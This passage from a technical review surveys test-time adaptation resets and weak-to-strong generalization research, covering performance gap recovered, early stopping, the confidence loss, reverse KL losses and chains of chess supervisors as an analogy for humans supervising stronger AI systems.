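| ETA | 43.2 | 19.0 | 0.3 |
| ETA, selective resets | 51.2 | 41.9 | 17.1 |
| ROID | 49.9 | 40.5 | 12.5 |
| ROID, reset every 1,000 steps | 49.7 | 40.1 | 15.4 |
| ROID, selective resets | 51.4 | 42.8 | 22.2 |

The gain is large only on the hard streams, where the model is still wrong on more than three images in four. Lim and colleagues chose their settings on a small held-out part of the hard streams, which requires labels that a deployed system may not have. *RDumb++* (Mishra, 2026) also resets only when there are signs of trouble, and it gained two to three points over RDumb on the medium streams.

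Selective resets also let the model keep what it has learned. Over 20 visits to the same four kinds of damage, ROID with selective resets improved from 35.7% to 43.0%, while with fixed resets it stayed at about 36%. Class balance can make resets unnecessary, at least on shorter streams. Kang and Guo ran CAMA through all 15 kinds of damage in a row without a reset, and its accuracy stayed within 0.6 points of what it reached with a reset before each kind. On the same test, Tent and two other methods lost between 10% and 52%.

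In all these streams, the data shifts around the source without moving steadily away from it. CCC holds the unchanged model's accuracy constant by design, so the source model is as good an anchor at the end as at the beginning. With the rotated digits, however, the source model mislabels about two thirds of them by the end. A reset at that point would discard the gains from gradual self-training, and adapting again from the source would recover almost none of them. A frozen source model used as the teacher would keep supplying wrong labels.

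When the data keeps shifting further from the source, sharpening therefore needs a reference that moves with the data but does not just repeat the model's latest mistakes. In gradual self-training, the previous model is that reference for the hard-label student, as long as each shift is smaller than the margin. Known class proportions can also help, because they still hold when the source model has become useless, but they only keep the model from predicting a single class. If the classes are balanced, for example, a boundary in the wrong direction can still match the proportions by splitting the data evenly.

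## Weak models supervising stronger ones, and chains of supervisors

In most of the cases so far, teacher and student had the same abilities, so the student could correct wrong labels only because of the shape of the data or a limit on its own flexibility. A more capable student may also have learned things its teacher has not. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) trained large language models on labels from much smaller ones to see how far this extra knowledge helps. The experiments, run at OpenAI, stand in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. Companies train chatbots on human judgements of their answers, which works only while people can tell good answers from bad ones, and few people could reliably judge a million lines of complicated code.

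When a weak model supervises a stronger one, the roles of teacher, student and pseudo-label are the same as in self-training. However, the teacher makes errors because it is not good enough at the task, rather than because the data have changed, as they do under gradual shift.

### What the experiments measure

Each experiment has three steps.

1. Fine-tune a small pretrained model on true labels. This is the weak supervisor. Record its predictions on examples it has not trained on.
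2. Fine-tune a large pretrained model on those predictions.
3. Fine-tune another copy of the large model on true labels. Its accuracy is the ceiling.

The performance gap recovered (PGR) is the share of the distance from supervisor to ceiling that the student covers:

$$\mathrm{PGR}=\frac{\text{student}-\text{supervisor}}{\text{ceiling}-\text{supervisor}}$$

A student no better than its supervisor has a PGR of 0%, and one that does as well as if it had trained on true labels has a PGR of 100%. In one test, the supervisor was AlexNet, an old image classifier with 56.6% accuracy. Burns and colleagues used its labels to train a classifier on top of each of two newer networks that had learned from images without labels. One reached 60.7%, compared with 63.7% when trained on true labels, for a PGR of 58%. The other was more accurate at 64.2%, but its PGR was only 42% because training on true labels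 gave 74.9%.

The main experiments used GPT-4-family models whose training compute spanned seven orders of magnitude. The table shows the results of plain fine-tuning on weak labels.

| Task | Form of the weak labels | PGR |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language benchmarks, two classes each | Probabilities | Above 20% even with very weak supervisors, often above 50% for the largest students |
| Chess puzzles (find the best next move) | The supervisor's top move | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, above 40% for some small gaps |
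| Reward modelling (predict which of two chatbot answers people prefer) | Probabilities | About 10%, almost never above 20% |

Nearly all students beat their supervisors, but they recovered very little on the reward task, which is closest to how companies train chatbots. The type of label varies with the task, so the table cannot show whether hard or soft labels work better.

### How much the student copies

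With unlimited data, a student flexible enough to fit the weak labels would reproduce them exactly and have a PGR of zero. The students in these experiments reproduced them only in part. Suppose a supervisor is right on 70% of the examples. A perfect student would agree with it on 70%, so a student that agrees on 80% must repeat its mistakes on at least 10% of the examples. Burns and colleagues often found agreement noticeably above the supervisor's accuracy. But the larger students repeated fewer of the supervisor's mistakes than the smaller ones, although they had more capacity to learn them.

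The kind of mistakes a supervisor makes matters as much as the number. In one test by Burns and colleagues, the supervisor was a linear classifier that used only some of the student's features, so the student could imitate it perfectly and hardly improved on it. When they replaced these labels with equally inaccurate ones whose errors were random, the student became far more accurate than its labels. In another test, they added a sentence stating the weak label to every question, and PGR fell from about 20% to 0.2%.

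One weakness of the analogy with human supervision is that future models trained on large amounts of human text may predict human judgements very well, including mistaken ones, whereas these students had never been trained to predict a small model's mistakes.

Regularization made a large difference in the 2020 experiments, but Burns and colleagues found no significant improvement from stronger weight decay, dropout or restricting fine-tuning to small changes in each layer. They suggest that these methods matter more when the student can fit the weak labels well. That may explain the difference, since a self-training student starts as a copy of its teacher and is therefore the extreme case of a student that can fit its teacher's labels.

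### Stopping early

Students of much weaker supervisors often improved at first and then got worse during their first pass through the training data. Since they had not yet seen any example twice, they were learning the supervisor's general pattern of mistakes.

On the language benchmarks, stopping at the point of highest accuracy on true labels raised PGR by 15 percentage points compared with training to the end. Stopping by agreement with held-out weak labels, which needs no true labels, raised it by only about 5 points. On the reward task, stopping at the best point raised PGR by about 5 points.

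Unlike a gradual self-training student, which starts at its teacher's decision boundary, a weak-to-strong student starts from its own pretrained weights, so stopping training early keeps it from learning its teacher's mistakes.

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably* (Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) studies a setting in which early stopping is essential. The teacher and student are networks whose first layer is random and fixed, so training adjusts only the last layer. The student is much wider than the teacher and can copy it exactly. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) derives the student's error in this setting at every stopping time.

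The gain comes from the makeup of the teacher's output. If the true function is scaled so that its average square is 1, and the teacher fits it as well as its limited width allows, with a squared error of $\varepsilon$, then the teacher's output is $1-\varepsilon$ times the true function plus stray components with an average square of $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)$. The shortfall in the true function contributes $\varepsilon^2$ to the error, and the stray components contribute the rest. The student starts at zero and after time $t$ has learned a share $1-e^{-\psi t}$ of each component of this output, where $\psi$ measures how strongly the student's features represent that component, so it learns components with larger $\psi$ faster. The table uses $\varepsilon=0.1$, with $\psi=1$ for the true function and $\psi=0.01$ for the stray components.

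| Training time | Error in the true function | Error from stray components | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.186 | 0.000 | 0.186 |
| 5 | 0.011 | 0.000 | 0.011 |
| 100 | 0.010 | 0.036 | 0.046 |
| 1,000 | 0.010 | 0.090 | 0.100 |

At the best stopping time, the student's error is close to $\varepsilon^2=0.01$, a tenth of its teacher's. It cannot go lower, because the student can't detect the shortfall from the labels. Oliveira and Paquette show that, for any target, the student's error can't fall below the square of the teacher's, and that a well-chosen stopping time reaches that order of magnitude when the target has a single level of complexity. A target that mixes several levels may need a different stopping time for each, which makes the gain smaller. Their formulas are approximations for high-dimensional data, but they match simulations closely.

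A classifier can learn from a teacher that is barely better than chance, even though the limit allows a squared error of 0.9 to fall only to 0.81. The student with that error outputs about 0.1 times the true function, so all its answers are right if only the sign matters. *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting* studies a case where the teacher's labels approach random guessing. Depending on the conditions, the student either generalizes well or ends up guessing too. It fits the weak labels exactly, so early stopping isn't involved.

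### When early stopping is unnecessary

Oh and colleagues find both behaviours in one setting. In their simulated data, 30% of the examples contain only features that are hard to learn. The weak model guesses on these and is 85.1% accurate overall. The strong model can learn the hard features from examples that contain both easy and hard features, because the weak model uses the easy ones to label those examples correctly.

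With 75 examples, the student memorized the labels and did no better than its teacher. With 2,000, it also fitted every weak label, including the wrong ones, but was still more accurate than its teacher at the end of training. With 20,000, it was nearly perfect early on, then declined as it learned the wrong labels. Only the largest data set required early stopping. A test on altered handwritten digits showed a similar pattern. The student was 1.4 points less accurate than its teacher with 500 examples, 2.4 points more accurate with 1,000 and 0.7 points more accurate with 2,500. Accuracy varied by one to four points between runs, so this rise and fall is only suggestive.

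An explicit penalty can have some of the same effect. Moniri and Hassani (2025), in *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, analyse linear regression with a penalty on the squared weights of both models. They prove that the student beats its teacher only if the teacher's penalty was too small. For example, if signal and label noise have equal variance and the teacher trains without a penalty on twice as many examples as there are input dimensions, the squared error of its weights is 1.0. A student with unlimited unlabelled data and a penalty of 1 halves those weights, which reduces the error to 0.5. If the teacher had used the best penalty, its error would have been 0.41.

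This gain would not improve a classifier whose boundary passes through the origin, since halving every weight changes no predicted class. The theorem also shows that if the student has fewer examples than input dimensions, only a middle range of penalties helps, and sometimes none does. Moniri and Hassani then let the student's penalty vary by direction. If this variation suits the task, the student can beat even a teacher with the best uniform penalty, which is one way to represent the benefit of better pretraining. *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Features Ridge Regression* finds that penalized random-feature students can even improve the scaling law, which describes how test error falls as resources grow.

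Large networks may not need early stopping when the wrong labels are random. In *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?*, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026) trained networks to tell cats from dogs on a training set in which 20% of the images were car photographs with random labels. Small and shallow networks got worse at telling cats from dogs as they memorized the car labels. Larger, deeper networks reached their best accuracy only after memorizing all the car labels.

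They then solve a simpler case exactly. The model compares each new input with the training inputs through a fixed similarity function. This function has a linear part of strength $\mu_1$, which learns the true rule, and a nonlinear part of strength $\mu_\star$, which can memorize individual labels. If a share $\varepsilon$ of the labels is random, early stopping helps exactly when

$$\frac{\mu_1}{\mu_\star}>\left[\frac{\pi}{2(1-\varepsilon)^2}-1\right]^{-1/2}$$

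The threshold falls from 1.03 when 10% of the labels are random to 0.55 when 40% are, so early stopping helps more models as the noise grows. In these cases, the best weight penalty works even better than early stopping. In the example mapped in detail, early stopping improves accuracy by only a few tenths of a percentage point.

These results are compatible with those of Burns and colleagues. A network can memorize a random label without changing its answers on other examples, but a weak supervisor's mistakes follow a pattern that the student can learn and apply to new examples.

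### The confidence loss

To reduce imitation, Burns and colleagues let the student train partly on its own answers. Let $p_w$ be the supervisor's probability for class $+1$ and $p'$ the student's, and write $\mathrm{CE}(q,p')$ for the log loss of the student against a label $q$. The loss is

$$(1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{CE}(p_w,\,p')+\alpha\,\mathrm{CE}(\hat p,\,p')$$

where $\hat p$ is the student's own hard label, 1 if $p'$ is above a threshold and 0 otherwise. They set the threshold so that half of each batch gets each label. The weight $\alpha$ rises from 0 to its maximum over the first 20% of training. The maximum is 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the rest.

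The added term trains the student on its own hard labels, which change at every step, much like the sharpening that made image classifiers collapse. The even split keeps the student from collapsing by putting everything in one class. This split requires knowing the class shares, which were about equal in these benchmarks.

With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median PGR on the language benchmarks from about 25% to nearly 80%. It also reduced the benefit of early stopping. Choosing the stopping point with true labels instead of weak labels added about 5 points of PGR, compared with 15 for plain training on pairs with a large gap.

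A confident student may override correct labels and entrench its own errors, because the loss is the same as training on the single label $(1-\alpha)p_w+\alpha\hat p$. Suppose $\alpha=0.75$, the threshold is 0.5 and the student currently favours class $-1$, so $\hat p=0$. The combined label is then at most 0.25, whatever probability the supervisor gives class $+1$. If the supervisor gives class $+1$ a probability of 0.9, the combined label exceeds 0.5 only while $\alpha$ is below 0.44, which is roughly the first 12% of training. After that, only the labels of other examples can change the student's answer on this one.

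On the language benchmarks, the student agreed with its supervisor less often, mainly because it repeated fewer of the supervisor's mistakes. In a few of the best cases, its answers were correct more often than they matched the labels it had trained on.

The confidence loss did not help everywhere:

- It did slightly worse than plain training for smaller students, and sometimes lowered accuracy when supervisor and student were close in size.
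- It helped little or did harm on data sets where larger models do worse even with true labels.
- When the question stated the weak label, PGR with the confidence loss averaged 4.6%, compared with about 80% on the original tasks.
- Related losses that simply reward certainty failed when one class was much more common than the other.
- The even split is practical only for tasks with a few classes, so it does not extend easily to choosing chess moves or writing text.

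### Which way to measure disagreement

A student can also avoid some mistakes if the loss penalizes disagreement with the teacher less when the student is confident. *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares the usual forward KL divergence, which averages over the teacher's probabilities, with reverse KL divergence, which averages over the student's. It also tests reverse cross-entropy, which swaps teacher and student in the ordinary log loss.

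For two classes, let $s$ and $s'$ be the teacher's and student's scores and $p$ and $p'$ their probabilities for class $+1$. Differentiating each loss gives the push on the student's score:

- Forward KL (soft labels): $p-p'$
- Hard label for class $+1$: $1-p'$
- Reverse KL: $(s-s')\,p'(1-p')$
- Reverse cross-entropy: $s\,p'(1-p')$

The table gives these pushes when the teacher is 90% sure of class $+1$.

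| Student's probability for class +1 | Forward KL | Hard label | Reverse KL | Reverse cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.88 | 0.98 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| 50% | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| 90% | 0 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.20 |

When a student confidently disagrees with its teacher, forward KL and hard labels push it strongly, while reverse KL and reverse cross-entropy push it weakly. All four push an unsure student with similar strength. Both KL losses vanish when the student matches its teacher, so neither would change a self-training student that starts as a copy. Reverse cross-entropy would, because it is lowest when the student is fully certain of the teacher's preferred class. It acts like a hard label whose strength grows with the teacher's confidence, from 0.04 at 51% to 2.2 at 90%.

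Yao and colleagues trained GPT-2 models of different sizes to judge which of two chatbot answers is more helpful or less harmful. Reverse KL beat forward KL in all 12 settings, and reverse cross-entropy matched or beat ordinary cross-entropy in 10. They saw similar trends with Pythia models. On the harmlessness data, reverse cross-entropy also beat ordinary cross-entropy when they added Burns and colleagues' confidence loss to both. The largest model was small by current standards, and they warn that reverse losses may amplify extreme noise and a weak model's biases. The table shows why, since a student that is confidently wrong resists correction as strongly as one that is confidently right.

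They also prove that reverse KL makes the student better than its teacher by at least as much as the two disagree, if training adjusts only the student's last layer and some setting of that layer gives the true answers. This condition is strong, and without it a student that disagrees with its teacher may be better or worse.

### A chain of chess models

On chess, plain training worked when the supervisor was only a little weaker than the student and failed when it was much weaker. Burns and colleagues therefore put two models of intermediate size between the weakest and the strongest. Each model learned from the one before and then labelled a fresh set of 50,000 puzzles for the next. With this chain, accuracy kept rising as the student grew, whereas it levelled off with direct supervision. The largest students gained most from the chain.

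To see why a chain can help, suppose the four models' ceilings are evenly spaced and each step recovers the same share of the gap between the supervisor's performance and the student's ceiling.

| Share recovered at each step | Total after three steps |
|---|---|
| 10% | 19% |
| 25% | 42% |
| 40% | 61% |
| 50% | 71% |

A chain of supervisors should help a great deal in chess, because recovering 40% of the performance gap per step is plausible when gaps are small, and direct supervision by the smallest models recovered almost nothing. In preliminary tests on the language benchmarks, a chain brought only small gains. Direct supervision already recovered about half of even a large gap on those benchmarks, and the share recovered was often lower for smaller students, so splitting the gap into three small steps added little.

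The result on the reward task is harder to explain. The chain brought no improvement, although a constant 10% per step would nearly double the total. Perhaps an intermediate student is a worse teacher than its accuracy suggests. One model of the same family has already learned the mistakes it inherits, so the next may learn them more easily. A test could compare the intermediate student with an equally accurate supervisor trained on true labels.

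The chess chain also differs from gradual self-training in how we judge whether a step is small. In the margin theorem, we compare how far the data move with the width of the margin. Here the data do not move, and the step is a difference in model size. We have no comparable distance for that difference, so we can only judge the step by how much of the gap the student recovers.

### Passing labels along a chain

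The following inferences combine these results with the earlier ones on self-training. Burns and colleagues' three-transfer chess chain directly tests only some of these inferences.

The supervisor's probabilities are worth passing to the student if they are reliable. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) bounds the student's errors and finds that the weak model must be both accurate and well calibrated. Burns and colleagues' weak labels were well calibrated, but training only on the most confident 5% to 20% of each class helped when the labels were around 60% accurate and not when they were 70% to 80% accurate. Reverse cross-entropy instead weights labels by confidence, which keeps all the examples.

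The confidence loss makes this harder at the next link in the chain. With $\alpha=0.75$ and a threshold of 0.5, it pulls the student's probabilities below 25% or above 75% on every example, even when the student has no good reason to be sure. If that student becomes a supervisor, its labels no longer show which answers are doubtful. Fixing this would require recalibrating the student on some true labels, or passing on the probabilities of a copy trained without the confidence loss.

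To limit imitation, each supervisor should label examples it did not train on, as in the chess chain, because it may repeat the labels it received for its own training examples. The inputs should not reveal the label or who produced it, because the added sentence removed the gain so completely.

Making the student better at the task without labels also helps. On the reward task, Burns and colleagues first trained the student to predict the text of the chatbot answers, ignoring which ones people preferred. This raised PGR by 10 to 20 points, and PGR reached 30% to 40% when they also stopped training at the best moment.

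Small steps between supervisor and student suit tasks like chess, where the share recovered falls quickly as the gap grows. In other tasks, extra links may add only more chances for error, and in the margin theorem's worst case the errors multiply. The confidence loss also combines poorly with chains, because it works best across large gaps and can do harm across the small gaps that a chain creates.

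If the tasks get harder along the chain, the data shift as well, and the problem becomes more like gradual self-training. Burns and colleagues fine-tuned models with correct labels on easy chess puzzles only. The models improved on somewhat harder puzzles but not on the hardest, where they sometimes got slightly worse. Because even correct labels on easy puzzles did not help with the hardest ones, a chain would have to raise the difficulty gradually and label new puzzles at each level.

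**Outside checks.** When a chain trains only on its own labels, there is no way to tell whether a student that departs from its teacher is correcting an error or making one. Li and Cai's two cases, which differ only in the unknown truth, show that more unlabelled data does not solve this problem. True labels can identify the best time to stop training, which on the language benchmarks gave a PGR 10 points higher than weak labels achieved. They can also be used to train a new last layer for the student. On a subset of those benchmarks, a linear classifier trained with true labels on the original model's features was 72% accurate. The same procedure reached 78% after the model had been fine-tuned on weak labels, compared with 82% for fine-tuning entirely on true labels.

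Comparing a student with its teacher takes fewer true labels if the labels go to examples where the two disagree. With two classes, exactly one of them is right on each such example. If they disagree on 10% of the inputs, 100 true labels for disputed examples are as informative about which model is better as 1,000 labels for random ones. If the student is right on 65 of the 100, it is almost certainly the better model, but if it is right on only 35, the next model in the chain should learn from the teacher instead. This method misses mistakes that both models make, so a chain also needs some checks on examples where they agree. It also requires someone who can judge the disputed answers, which may be the hardest part when systems are more capable than their supervisors.
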